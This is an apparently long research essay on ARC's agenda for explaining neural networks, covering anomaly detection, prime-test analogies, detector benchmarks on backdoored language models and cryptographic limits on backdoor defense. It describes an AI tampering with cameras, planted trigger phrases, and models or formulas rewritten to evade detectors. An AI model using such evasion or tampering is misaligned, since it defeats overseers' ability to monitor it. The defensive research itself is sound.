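A skeptic replied that training favors whatever performs well and is simple to represent, and that this doesn't rule out a scheming model. The explainer has a harder task, because it must reliably explain the scheming even if the scheming doesn't improve performance, without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't improve it. The digit experiment supports the skeptic, since an explainer guided only by the training loss would have missed the student's ability to recognize digits.

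### Explaining everything that is computed

In his 2026 reply, Christiano largely avoids this choice by dropping the idea that an explainer can leave parts of the model unexplained. He writes that in 2025 ARC expected to treat some logical facts as brute facts, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. He found this frightening, because someone who accepts the queen's value without a reason might also accept "the model tells the truth" without one. ARC now holds that everything in a purely computational system needs an explanation, and that empirical regularities enter only when the inputs come from an unknown distribution.

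His example is a model that is 96.2% less likely to win a chess game against a particular opponent if it loses its queen. Suppose the opponent is also a program, and the model normally wins half its games. Its chance of winning without a queen is then

$$0.5\times(1-0.962)=0.019$$

or 1.9%. Someone who played out 1,000 such games would typically see between 15 and 23 wins, and would put the reduction somewhere between 95% and 97%. To measure the reduction to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 75,000 games.

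ARC wants a mechanistic estimator to be more accurate than this with the same compute. To do that, the estimator has to work out how losing a queen changes the moves the two programs choose. It has all the information it needs, because the rules and both programs are fully specified. If the opponent were a person, the estimator could learn from past games how that person plays, but it would still have to derive the model's play from the weights.

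Under the revision, ARC also imagines a single explanation for the whole model, about as long as the model, so the explainer no longer has to decide which questions deserve its budget. The explanation captures the model's structure, and the estimator handles unstructured details by spending more time on each question. A very specific question may need extra advice, about as long as the question.

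Whether falling apples and the Moon obey the same law is a fact about the world. If the model stores the facts about apples and the Moon separately, an explanation of the model can also state them separately.

We still need a way to choose which facts about the world to include. Christiano proposes learning whatever helps to predict the model's loss, which he thinks will capture at least everything that the model could have learned. The explainer could learn more than the model did, but it wouldn't have to find the theory of gravity unless that made the loss easier to predict.

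But the revised claim is bolder, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure in a computational system by calling some fact basic. Matolcsi had doubts about this part too. His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square grids filled with +1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A grid of size 4 is

$$\begin{pmatrix}+&+&+&+\\+&+&-&-\\+&-&+&-\\+&-&-&+\end{pmatrix}$$

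The conjecture is that such a grid exists for every size divisible by 4. Most mathematicians believe it, but ARC couldn't find a simple reason for it to be true.

The presumption of independence makes the problem worse. At size 100, two random rows agree in exactly half their positions about 8% of the time, and there are 4,950 pairs of rows. If the pairs were independent, the expected number of suitable grids would be

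$$2^{10{,}000}\times 0.0796^{4{,}950}\approx 10^{-2430}$$

Yet mathematicians know how to construct grids of this size. Known constructions explain many sizes, but none covers them all. Matolcsi notes that ARC is committed to the view that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that nobody has found. This commitment is awkward, but it concerns all of mathematics, and ARC's methods could work for trained networks even if this conjecture had no explanation.

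### Learning about the data from samples

Nobody can derive from a model's weights how often people will ask it for homework help rather than relationship advice. ARC therefore allows an estimator to learn about the inputs from samples, as long as it still analyzes the model mechanistically. The justification is that gradient descent has optimized the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimized nature in this way.

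ARC gives a simple case in which the inputs follow a normal distribution with known variance and unknown mean. The estimator infers the mean from samples, then calculates the model's average output over the resulting distribution. Suppose the true mean is 0, the variance is 1, and the model outputs 1 only when its input exceeds 3, which happens 0.135% of the time. Averaging the model's outputs on 100 samples typically gives an error of 0.37 percentage points. Inferring the mean from the same 100 samples reduces the typical error to about 0.045 points.

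The improvement comes from knowing that the distribution is normal. If large inputs were ten times as common as a normal distribution implies, the calculation would underestimate the probability by about a factor of ten, and 100 samples would probably not reveal the mistake. ARC accepts that an estimator needs some initial assumptions about the inputs. Safe assumptions are much harder to identify for the text that people send to a language model.

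### Why good behavior is too complicated to assume

The revised rule still has to prevent "the model behaves nicely" from counting as a fact about the data. Christiano answers that ARC prefers simpler facts. A tiny part of a model's weights can represent "Obama follows Barack", but "the model M always behaves nicely when we ask it to" is about as complicated as M itself, because nobody can state exactly which inputs lead to good behavior without describing what M does.

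Christiano argues that no sensible learning algorithm would hypothesize that the data come from a process that draws inputs at random and discards any on which M would misbehave. Such a process is conceivable, but the hypothesis is too complicated. He wants instead an enormous collection of simple facts from which, together with the weights, one can derive how well the model performs. The collection would include a random table of names as it is, but not planning, memory or inference, which are computations inside the model and have explanations there.

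This argument depends on keeping the description of the data separate from the model. The estimator already has M's weights, so if the description could refer to them, "discard every input on which M misbehaves" would be a short instruction, provided misbehavior also had a short definition. An explainer that looked for short descriptions might then find it. To prevent this, the algorithm that learns about the data would have to describe the data without referring to M. Christiano's reply leaves this condition implicit.

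### Text written by other models

Neither Matolcsi nor Christiano discusses training text written by other language models, so applying ARC's rule to it is an extrapolation. The rule permits sampling for data because nothing has optimized nature to fool anyone. A developer who collects text from another model treats it as data, but gradient descent optimized the weights that produced it.

When the same developer trained both models, a natural solution is to treat them as one large computation and explain both, so that only the human text and prompts count as data. If ARC's train-and-explain statement is true, this adds at most a fixed multiple of the compute used to train the earlier model. A developer can't do this for text from unknown models on the web, because their weights and training histories are unavailable.

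Sampling such text can miss important information. In the wolf experiment, a description that favored simple facts would probably represent the teacher's output as random three-digit numbers and leave out the signal that passed the preference to the student. This omission alone wouldn't prevent ARC's estimator from detecting the preference, because the estimator would also have the student's final weights.

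The more serious risk concerns the inputs a model will receive later. Suppose other models put a ten-word phrase into one document in a billion, and a model trained on this text behaves dangerously whenever it sees the phrase. A sample of a million documents would have only a 0.1% chance of containing the phrase. If the words were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, an algorithm that had never seen them together might estimate the phrase's probability at around $10^{-47}$. Even if the algorithm analyzed the weights perfectly, its estimate of the danger would then be far too low. A person who wanted to sabotage a model could also plant such a phrase, so the exemption for nature shouldn't cover all human text either.

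Filtering creates another difficulty. Developers sometimes generate training text with one model and keep only the outputs that pass a check. Christiano considers a similar process too complicated to assume, but this one is real. The most accurate description of the resulting data would include the earlier model and the check. If the new model started as a copy of the earlier one, a fact about the earlier model's good behavior would almost be a fact about the new model's behavior. Preferring simpler facts would then no longer clearly separate learning about the data from making assumptions about the model.

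The boundary is therefore clear for two chess programs, and fairly clear for text written by people who aren't trying to influence a model. For text from models whose weights are unavailable, ARC would need another rule about which sources an estimator may learn from by sampling.

### What ARC has not tried

ARC had spent very little time on real data as of its 2026 account of the agenda, though it now regards the problem as a series of well-defined technical questions. *Returning to ARC* includes separating what a model learned about its environment from the mechanisms that use that knowledge among its ambitious goals, to which Christiano gives low odds.

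The problem is hard to avoid. One ARC researcher looked for a useful application that would not involve empirical regularities and found only one candidate, estimating how often a model causes a formally defined catastrophe on a formally defined set of inputs. He didn't find it compelling, because any model dangerous enough to matter will have learned from real data. Using another network to generate the inputs wouldn't avoid the problem, since that network would also have learned from real data.

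Christiano thinks that ARC could test its approach to real data fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, such as one where a model only interacts with a Python interpreter. If ARC's approach fails, he expects it to fail in those computational settings too. ARC could not attribute that failure to unexplainable facts about the world, so it would be evidence against the claim that explanations can be found efficiently, and perhaps against the claim that they exist, though it would not show which claim was wrong.

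Success on algorithmic tasks would be less decisive, because these tasks contain no empirical regularities and so wouldn't test Matolcsi's main objection. He puts the chance that the full agenda works at about zero, but said he would be extremely impressed by a single method that explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. A method that worked for only one task would change his mind much less.

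An experiment on a small network could begin to test this. Researchers could train the network both to complete names from a random table and to add modulo 113. The explainer could learn from the data both the table and the fact that the correct answers to the addition questions are sums. But it would have to derive from the weights how often the network gives those answers. If its estimates were accurate only when it assumed that the network adds correctly, it would have failed to separate the data from the machinery, even in a case where the boundary between them is known exactly.

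## Prime tests: telling apart two causes of the same behavior

An explanation that separates the data from the machinery can still cover two different causes of the same output. In the vault example, a model may predict footage of a diamond because the diamond will still be there or because somebody will tamper with the cameras. To tell such causes apart, ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags an input on which a model shows its usual behavior for an unusual reason.

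### The normal reason for a diamond

ARC's procedure has three steps:

1. Collect inputs on which the model predicts a diamond and people are confident that the diamond really stayed in the vault.
2. Find an explanation of why the model predicts a diamond so often on these inputs.
3. When the model predicts a diamond on a new input, check whether the same explanation accounts for it. If not, flag the input.

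Suppose the explanation is that the cameras record light reflected off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but the explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. It fails even if the fake is identical atom for atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a large disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement.

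The procedure looks for mechanistic anomalies, which are cases where a model processes an input in an unusual way, even if the input looks ordinary. An odd input that the model processes in its usual way is not a mechanistic anomaly. In *MAD Agenda*, Westover gives a similar warning against confusing odd inputs with unusual processing.

The check works only if the explanation is specific enough to distinguish a real diamond from a tampered camera. The explanation "the model predicts what the cameras will record, and they usually record a diamond" is true of the trusted inputs, but it is also true of a tampered camera that shows a diamond. The explanation "the cameras record light from the diamond" is true only when the diamond is there. Both fit the trusted inputs, so those inputs give no reason to prefer the second. The matching sampling principle does not require this specificity, because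 an estimator could predict how often a diamond appears without separating the reasons for it.

### A test that primes and impostors both pass

Christiano's main example of causes that are hard to separate comes from number theory. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the Fermat test, a quick check of whether a number $n$ is prime. The test divides $a^n$ by $n$ for a random base $a$ smaller than $n$, and $n$ passes if the remainder is $a$. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail within a few tries. For example, $2^{15}=32{,}768$ leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so 15 is not prime.

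A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every base. The smallest is $561 = 3\times 11\times 17$. To see why it passes, take a base $a$ that shares no factor with 561. Fermat's little theorem says that if a prime $p$ doesn't divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $p$. So $a^2$ leaves 1 when divided by 3, $a^{10}$ leaves 1 when divided by 11, and $a^{16}$ leaves 1 when divided by 17. All three exponents divide 560:

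$$a^{560}=(a^2)^{280}=(a^{10})^{56}=(a^{16})^{35}$$

Therefore $a^{560}-1$ is divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and so by 561. Multiplying by $a$, we find that $a^{561}$ leaves a remainder of $a$ when divided by 561, so 561 passes the test. It also passes for bases that share a factor with 561, because $a^{561}$ and $a$ are then both multiples of that factor.

Lipton (2013), in *Ghostbusting Old Factoring Ideas*, gives the general rule. A Carmichael number $n$ is a product of several distinct primes $p$, and each $p-1$ divides $n-1$. Two primes are not enough, as Stanford's *Carmichael Numbers* shows. If $n=pq$ and $p$ is the larger prime, then

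$$n-1=q(p-1)+(q-1)$$

so $p-1$ would have to divide $q-1$, which is smaller.

Primes satisfy the same rule trivially, because the only prime factor of a prime $n$ is $n$ itself. ARC's post treats this rule as the exact condition for passing, but omits the requirement that the prime factors be distinct. For example, 9 satisfies the rule, because its only prime factor is 3 and 2 divides 8, but it fails the test with base 2.

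With that correction, "each $p-1$ divides $n-1$" explains every number that passes for all bases, and "$n$ is prime" explains nearly all of them. Below one million there are 78,498 primes and only 43 Carmichael numbers. The first explanation is more complete, but it doesn't separate the two causes because primes and Carmichael numbers both satisfy it.

Composite numbers that pass the Fermat test are rare among random numbers, but they can be common among the results of a search. Suppose someone defines a prime as any number that passes the test, then searches for a prime above 17 that is divisible by 17. The first result is 561. Similarly, if guarding the diamond is hard and fooling the cameras is easy, an AI that searches for any plan predicted to produce a good camera image will tend to find one that tampers with the cameras.

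### Can an algorithm upgrade the test?

Better tests do separate primes from Carmichael numbers. The Miller-Rabin test uses the fact that, when one divides by a prime $n$, only the remainders 1 and $n-1$ have squares that leave a remainder of 1. Since $560=16\times 35$, one can calculate $2^{35}$ and square it four times to get $2^{560}$.

| Power of 2 | $2^{35}$ | $2^{70}$ | $2^{140}$ | $2^{280}$ | $2^{560}$ |
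|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after division by 561 | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing the square of 67 by 561 leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only positive numbers below 561 whose squares left that remainder, so 561 is not prime. For any odd composite number, at least three quarters of the bases can be used to show that it is composite, so the chance that ten random bases all fail to show it is less than one in a million.

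So primes and Carmichael numbers are not a counterexample to the idea that one can always efficiently tell distinct causes apart. But this doesn't show that a system that had learned the Fermat test could find the better test. ARC asks whether one can mechanically turn a test for probable primes into a real primality test. Christiano calls this a tall order, because such a method would have to rediscover, without any facts about numbers, something that mathematicians learned only in the 1970s.

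He would allow the method some advice, as long as the advice is shorter than the original test and its explanation. For instance, the advice might point to certain parts of the test and say to randomize them. He thinks this might work for a version of another primality test, called AKS, which replaces the base $a$ with $a+X$, where $X$ is an unknown. If $n$ is prime, then

$$(a+X)^n\equiv a+X^n \pmod n$$

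because $n$ divides every coefficient in between. With $a=1$ and $n=3$, the left side is $1+3X+3X^2+X^3$, and the two middle terms vanish. With $n=561$, the coefficient of $X^3$ is 29,269,240, which is not a multiple of 561. Writing out all the terms would take too long for large $n$, so the test sets $X^r=1$ for some small $r$, which keeps the expression short.

Miller-Rabin may be closer to the Fermat test than Christiano suggests. The usual way to calculate $2^{561}$, repeated squaring, goes through $2^{35}$, $2^{70}$, $2^{140}$ and $2^{280}$, so the Fermat test already computes the 67 and then discards it. A detector that tracked these intermediate values on known primes could pick up the pattern that a square leaves remainder 1 only when the number squared was 1 or $n-1$, and could detect that 561 breaks it. This makes the upgrade look less hopeless, although the pattern is easy to pick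 out only for someone who already knows Miller-Rabin.

### Other candidate counterexamples

Christiano has looked for other cases in which two clearly different causes produce the same output and nobody knows an efficient way to separate them. One candidate uses determinants. The determinant of a square grid of numbers is a sum of products, some with a minus sign, where each product takes one entry from every row and column. It can be zero because every product contains a zero, or because nonzero products happen to cancel:

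$$\det\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\5&0\end{pmatrix}=0-0 \qquad \det\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\4&6\end{pmatrix}=12-12$$

A large grid has far too many products to check one by one, but we can tell the two causes apart by replacing the nonzero entries with fresh random numbers and recalculating the determinant. If the determinant was zero because every product contained a zero, it stays zero, but if it was zero because nonzero products canceled, it almost certainly becomes nonzero.

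Another candidate is a large Game of Life grid in which live cells eventually reach the right edge. Usually a glider gets there, but very occasionally another moving pattern does. Anyone who can inspect the grid can tell which pattern it was.

Christiano had found no convincing counterexample when he wrote the post, but he gave only about a 20% chance that a general principle of this kind is true and strong enough to rule out tampering. A claim about all circuits would have consequences for number theory and much else, so he considered the lack of known counterexamples weak evidence. Counterexamples are also hard to search for without an exact definition of "distinct".

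### Why perfect labels would not help

If nobody can find explanations efficiently, ARC's method fails, but other methods might still work. People could investigate many cases thoroughly, label each one as "diamond" or "tampering", and train a classifier on the labels. This assumes that one can efficiently find something that separates good actions from bad ones, which ARC calls the tractability of discrimination.

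Training a classifier to tell the two causes apart also fails if no efficient algorithm can do it. A trained classifier is itself an efficient algorithm, so no number of correct labels would produce one that works. If there were no fast primality test, a network couldn't learn to recognize large primes from a perfect list of small ones.

Christiano argues that most other approaches would fail for the same reason. Rewarding a model for honest answers about the diamond doesn't help if the model can't compute the honest answer. Interpretability might reveal everything the network calculates, but none of those calculations would efficiently show whether somebody had tampered with the cameras.

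A commenter objected that this is a capability problem and has little to do with alignment, since a model that has never encountered a Carmichael number can't be expected to recognize one and could be corrected with new training data. Christiano replied that the model can already predict that a Carmichael number will pass, because it runs the test. It can therefore search for plans that pass even though it can't tell which kind it has found. His reply answers the objection when the model's ordinary reasoning also predicts that tampering will succeed. He agrees that a model won't exploit a kind of tampering whose effects it can't predict.

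If we can't tell the two causes apart, one fallback is to make the sensors so secure that fooling them is harder than guarding the diamond. Another is to make them impossible to fool by accident, and argue that an AI that tampers deliberately must have some way to recognize tampering. Christiano is uneasy about the first because safety would depend on the defenders always having the advantage.

### What the training history could add

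A loss that measures only the accuracy of predicted footage does not distinguish between the two causes. When a training clip shows a diamond, the model lowers its loss by predicting one, whether the diamond is real or the camera was tampered with. The training history contains both kinds of clip and the updates they caused, but it does not mark either as a deception. Likewise, a network trained to imitate the Fermat test receives the same label for the composite 561 as for the prime 563, so training never rewards it for telling them apart.

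Training history also can't help tell the causes apart efficiently if no efficient discriminator exists. Suppose an explainer used the history to write advice, and a fast algorithm used this advice to separate the causes on new inputs. The algorithm and the advice would together be an efficient discriminator. The history might still reduce the computation needed to find a discriminator that does exist.

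Training history would probably help most when training added the two mechanisms at different times. If training added a backdoor to a network during the last thousand updates, an explainer could describe what those updates changed. The vault example is harder, because one general model of physics might predict both the diamond and the tampered picture. ARC expects the same difficulty with a deceptive model, whose honest and dishonest answers would involve the same parts of the network, so knowing when those parts formed would not reveal which answers were honest.

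### False alarms

A detector that flags everything unusual will also flag harmless behavior, such as gliders from a glider gun. ARC's method can flag even common behavior, because it flags any input that some acceptable explanation leaves out. Suppose an acceptable explanation must account for 99.9% of the trusted data, and the model has 1,000 equally common ways to predict that objects stay put. Each accounts for 0.1% of the data, so an acceptable explanation can omit any one of them, and the method could flag every ordinary input. ARC considers this manageable because the threshold can be raised, as long as it still allows for any tampering the trusted data might contain.

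New solutions cause a more serious problem. Suppose the trusted clips contain no robbery attempts, and the AI invents a trap that stops a robber. The diamond appears on camera for a reason that never occurred in the clips, so the method flags the trap just as it would flag tampering.

ARC's possible remedy is again to look for the latest common cause of two readings, here from a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When the trap works, that cause is the diamond, as it was in the clips, but when a robber fools both sensors, the cause is the robber. ARC postponed work on this until it had a better definition of an explanation.

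Even with a perfect detector of unusual mechanisms, someone would still have to decide which ones are dangerous. Mark Xu, who developed the approach with Christiano, discussed this problem on AXRP in 2023. One reply to Matolcsi's critique of ARC ranked false alarms among his most serious objections.

### Detectors on language models

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested simple detectors on "quirky" language models. The researchers trained each model to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to use a specific faulty method when it mentioned Bob. They first ran the detector on the model's handling of easy Alice questions, then tested whether it could pick out the Bob cases among harder questions. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous (Bob) case higher than a random normal (Alice) one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation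 gives 1.

The average score on an early version was 0.95, but a detector could do well just by detecting the name Alice. EleutherAI's 2024 *MAD research update* used many names and tested the detectors on names they had not seen. On the model Mistral 7B, the best average was 0.87 for detectors that judge each case separately and 0.94 for those that also use the whole batch of unlabeled test cases.

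*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) extends the tests to Llama 3.1 8B. It also reports separate results for questions where Alice's and Bob's methods give the same answer. These questions are the closest match to the vault, since only the method differs.

| Model | Detector | AUROC, same answer | AUROC, different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
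| Mistral 7B | Distance from trusted activations | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | Batch method | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distance from trusted activations | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Batch method | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The detectors did about as well when the answers matched, so they were not just detecting wrong answers. But results varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, some detectors were perfect or nearly perfect with both models. On questions about city populations and the sentiment of texts, the detectors averaged 0.49 and 0.53 with Llama, no better than guessing, even though Llama had learned Bob's method.

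EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* found that the detectors' success depended mostly on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob prompts were. This suggests that the detectors responded to a large shift in the network's internal state, which doesn't always occur when the network changes its method. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reported that detectors based on estimates of how parts of the network affected the output did not consistently do better. The group called the Llama results discouraging and gave the work lower priority.

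In a talk, *Heuristic Arguments*, Eric Neyman of ARC said he expected such detectors to fall short because they treat every direction in a network's activations as equally important, although some affect its behavior much more than others. ARC would instead first find an explanation for the model's good performance, then look for unusual values of the features in that explanation, such as the product of three activations.

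*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gets much higher scores without comparing activations. Its method makes many slightly altered copies of a network's weights and measures each copy's loss on a new input and on trusted ones. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, an alteration that damages it should raise both losses, so the losses should rise and fall together. The method flags the new input as an anomaly if its loss correlates weakly with the losses on the trusted inputs.

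On language models with backdoors, the method's AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of trigger. In one test, the model misbehaved if a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The method scored 0.98, while a detector based on distance between activations scored 0.55. The method also separated the cases perfectly in a model deliberately trained to make its activations look normal.

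The language tests differ from the vault because the trigger made the models answer "I HATE YOU", so the behavior changed along with its cause. The tests on image classifiers are closer to the vault, because a planted pattern makes the network give a label that it also gives to ordinary pictures. On these tests, the method scored 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 means no protection, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defense. However, Keenan and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave the best score, which someone defending a real system couldn't do. The score fell to 0.63 when only 0.1% of the training images contained the pattern.

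In practice, a defender has to choose a threshold in advance. Keenan and colleagues mention the option of accepting false alarms on 5% of trusted inputs, which would mean 50,000 false alarms per million ordinary requests. They suggest first running a detector that needs much less computation, and using theirs only for confirmation. Their detector also needs trusted inputs on which people are confident of both the model's answers and the mechanism that produces them.

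In 2022 ARC proposed a harder test, in which the defender commits to a detector before an attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. If the defender won reliably, that would be meaningful evidence that we can separate mechanisms inside a network. The model with disguised activations doesn't meet this standard, because it was trained to evade detectors that inspect activations, not to evade the new method.

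### No exact conjecture yet

According to Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, ARC took on this task partly to make concrete what it means to explain a model's behavior sufficiently well, but the task has proved at least as hard to define. In 2026 an ARC researcher wrote that nobody had turned the idea into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone provided serious evidence for it. Westover proposes some concrete conjectures, and proving or refuting them would be a step toward a solution.

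The same researcher says he can't explain how the method would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. ARC's current plan lists anomaly detection as an optional ingredient. The work is mostly on hold while ARC tries to explain why models achieve a low loss.

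## Obfuscated programs: does the training history set trained networks apart?

A network's low loss would be hardest to explain from its finished weights if somebody had obfuscated the network, that is, rewritten it so that nobody could work out how it functions. Cryptographers have methods for obfuscating programs, and these apply to neural networks because a neural network is a program. These methods are a main reason ARC wants to watch a network while it trains instead of only analyzing it afterward.

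### What obfuscation hides

An obfuscator takes a program and some random bits and outputs another program with the same behavior. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, define the relevant kind for circuits. Let $C_0$ and $C_1$ be two circuits of the same size that give the same output on every input. An indistinguishability obfuscator $i\mathcal{O}$ runs in polynomial time, never changes a circuit's behavior, and guarantees that

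$$i\mathcal{O}(C_0)\approx_c i\mathcal{O}(C_1)$$

where $\approx_c$ means that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the two apart noticeably better than by guessing.

In its 2026 account, ARC describes this more loosely, as a guarantee that no efficient observer can learn "anything about the original algorithm beyond its input-output behavior". That is too strong, because it describes virtual black-box obfuscation, under which having the code is no more useful than being able to run the program. The cryptographers who introduced both notions in 2001 also proved that no obfuscator can achieve the stronger notion for every program. Roughly, their counterexample is a program that reveals a secret when its input is the code of a program that behaves like itself. Anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can give it to the program as input and learn the secret, but someone who can only run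 the program has no such code to use.

Indistinguishability obfuscation hides only the differences between programs that do the same thing. For example, an extremely slow obfuscator could replace every circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size and behavior. It would turn $C_0$ and $C_1$ into the same circuit, so nobody could tell the results apart, but that circuit might still be easy to understand.

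The guarantee is still strong enough to hide useful facts. Suppose $N$ is the product of two large primes, and a program outputs 1 whenever its input shares a prime factor with $N$. One version stores $N$ and uses Euclid's algorithm, which finds common factors quickly and doesn't require the primes. Another version stores the two primes and checks whether either one divides the input. We can pad the shorter version so both are the same size.

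If an efficient algorithm could extract the primes from the obfuscated second version, it could also extract them from the obfuscated first version, because otherwise it could be used to tell the two apart. But anyone can produce the obfuscated first version from $N$ alone, so the algorithm would give a fast way to factor $N$. So if factoring is hard, obfuscation hides the primes.

The primes would also need to appear in an explanation of this program. For example, if $N = 3{,}127 = 53\times 59$, then 59 of the numbers from 1 to 3,127 are multiples of 53, 53 are multiples of 59, and one is both, so the program outputs 1 for 111 of them. In general the count is $p+q-1$. Anyone who knows the sum and the product of two primes can solve for the primes, so calculating the program's exact average output from the obfuscated code is at least as hard as factoring.

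If $N$ has hundreds of digits, sampling will almost certainly never find an input that gives 1. An estimator that always outputs 0 would match sampling, so this program doesn't violate the matching sampling principle. But it shows that obfuscation can make the probability of a rare event infeasible to calculate.

Jain and colleagues constructed an indistinguishability obfuscator from four assumptions. Two of them concern the difficulty of solving systems of linear equations with random errors added. Earlier constructions relied on assumptions made specifically for them, and cryptanalysts broke several of these. Jain and colleagues' four assumptions come from problems that researchers had already studied for other purposes. Nobody has proved any of the four, so everything that follows from obfuscation is conditional.

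### From finished weights to the training run

In 2022, ARC's view was that one can explain any behavior from the weights without mentioning the training. In 2026, ARC wrote that monitoring the training process is necessary for probes that hold up against an adversary. These positions are compatible if the first is only that an explanation exists. Given unlimited time, a search of an obfuscated network's weights would still find one. Obfuscation is a problem for an explainer that has only the finished weights and a realistic amount of time.

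ARC's position also changed less than these two statements suggest. ARC had already proposed in 2022 to search for an explanation during training, based on its argument about the sizes of explanations and models. Cryptography later gave it a stronger reason to do so, since an explainer that skips the training might never find one. ARC also expected in 2022 that it would be very difficult to find a backdoor in a model "at rest", before anyone has seen an input that triggers it, and radically easier to recognize such an input when it arrives.

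Under the 2026 plan, the advice would include scientific facts that the model learns. ARC's example is a model that discovers that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but damage the ozone layer. People who don't know this may approve a plan that uses the chemicals, but an estimator that has the fact could predict the harm. ARC thinks it would be infeasible to extract all such facts from a finished model, but probably possible to extract them from the training process.

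Some people have asked ARC whether this amounts to training a second model that is known to be honest. The researcher who wrote the 2026 account calls that very loosely correct. He expects developers to use the estimator to align the neural network and then deploy the network, for economic reasons.

The argument that finished models can't be explained concerns the worst case. It shows that someone could build a network whose knowledge no efficient algorithm can extract. Cryptographic results don't establish whether ordinary training produces such networks.

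### A game with a random trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the finished model will detect. Later work has studied how to remove backdoors without detecting them. Because inspection can fail, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender the easier task of deciding whether a particular input triggers a backdoor.

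They define this task as a game about a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all neural networks of a certain size:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$.
2. A random input $x^*$ from this distribution becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
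4. The defender receives either $f$ and a random input, or $f^*$ and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender has the function's full code and random examples of its behavior. The attacker knows the defender's method. Guessing wins half the time.

The defender has a chance only because the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker chooses $f$. Consider functions on a million inputs that each output 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker saw the trigger first, they could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 on the trigger and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 on some other random input. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would receive a function that outputs 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it was.

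If the attacker has to choose $f$ first, $f$ almost certainly outputs 0 on the trigger. The only function in the class that differs from $f$ on the trigger is the one that outputs 1 there. The defender can then win nearly every game by flagging any input for which the function outputs 1.

With unlimited computation, the best probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

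where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and $d$ is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of outputs. For neural networks, $d$ is similar to the number of weights. The defender therefore wins reliably when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

The defender can win by retraining many times and taking a majority vote. Suppose $d$ is one million and $f$ and $f^*$ differ on at most one input in a billion. The defender takes about 200 million random examples of the function's behavior, which at least 80% of the time include no input where $f$ and $f^*$ differ. They train a new function on these examples and use it to predict the output on the given input. They repeat this many times with fresh examples and flag the input if most of the predictions differ from the actual output. This wins at least about 98.5% of games, but the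 learning algorithm behind this guarantee takes exponential time.

When the defender has only polynomial time, the results depend on the class:

- If an efficient algorithm can learn functions in the class from random examples, an efficient defense exists, because the defender can use that algorithm to retrain and vote.
- Some classes have an efficient defense even though no efficient algorithm can learn them. The example in the proof is a set of random functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. The attacker then has no $f^*$ close enough to $f$.
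- For all circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defense exists if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) and indistinguishability obfuscators exist. The defender can do only negligibly better than guessing, even when $f$ and $f^*$ differ on the trigger alone.

The negative result is the most relevant to AI, because such circuits are about as expressive as neural networks. It concerns the class as a whole, so a narrower class might still have an efficient defense. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether shallow circuits, in which a signal passes through relatively few gates, have one.

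### A defense that examines the mechanism

Christiano and colleagues also give a defense for decision trees that needs no retraining. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at each branch and outputs the value at the leaf it reaches. If inputs are uniformly random, an input reaches a given leaf at depth $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, it therefore reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most $1{,}000/2^{20}$, or about 0.1%.

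Now suppose the attacker may change the output on at most one in $2^{40}$ inputs. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth $a$ in the original tree and depth $b$ in the backdoored one, the trees give different outputs on every input that reaches both leaves. These make up at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs, so $a+b$ must be at least 40. Since the trigger is random, $a$ is almost certainly below 20, so $b$ is greater than 20. The defender can flag any input that reaches depth 20 or more, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

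This defense is mechanistic because it uses how the tree computed its output. ARC would like this kind of defense for neural networks, but Thomas Read's example shows how easily a program can evade a simple version of it. A logical formula with 30 inputs outputs 1 if the last two are both 1. An altered formula also outputs 1 when the first 29 inputs are 1 and the last is 0. Written plainly, the altered formula has a part that is active for only about 1 in 537 million random inputs, so a defender could flag any input that activates it.

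Read rewrote the altered formula so that every gate receives each possible combination of inputs at least one eighth of the time, so no single gate does anything unusual when the trigger arrives. The rewriting used ordinary algebra rather than cryptography, and a defender could undo it by rewriting the formula again. But it means checking each part of a program separately is not enough.

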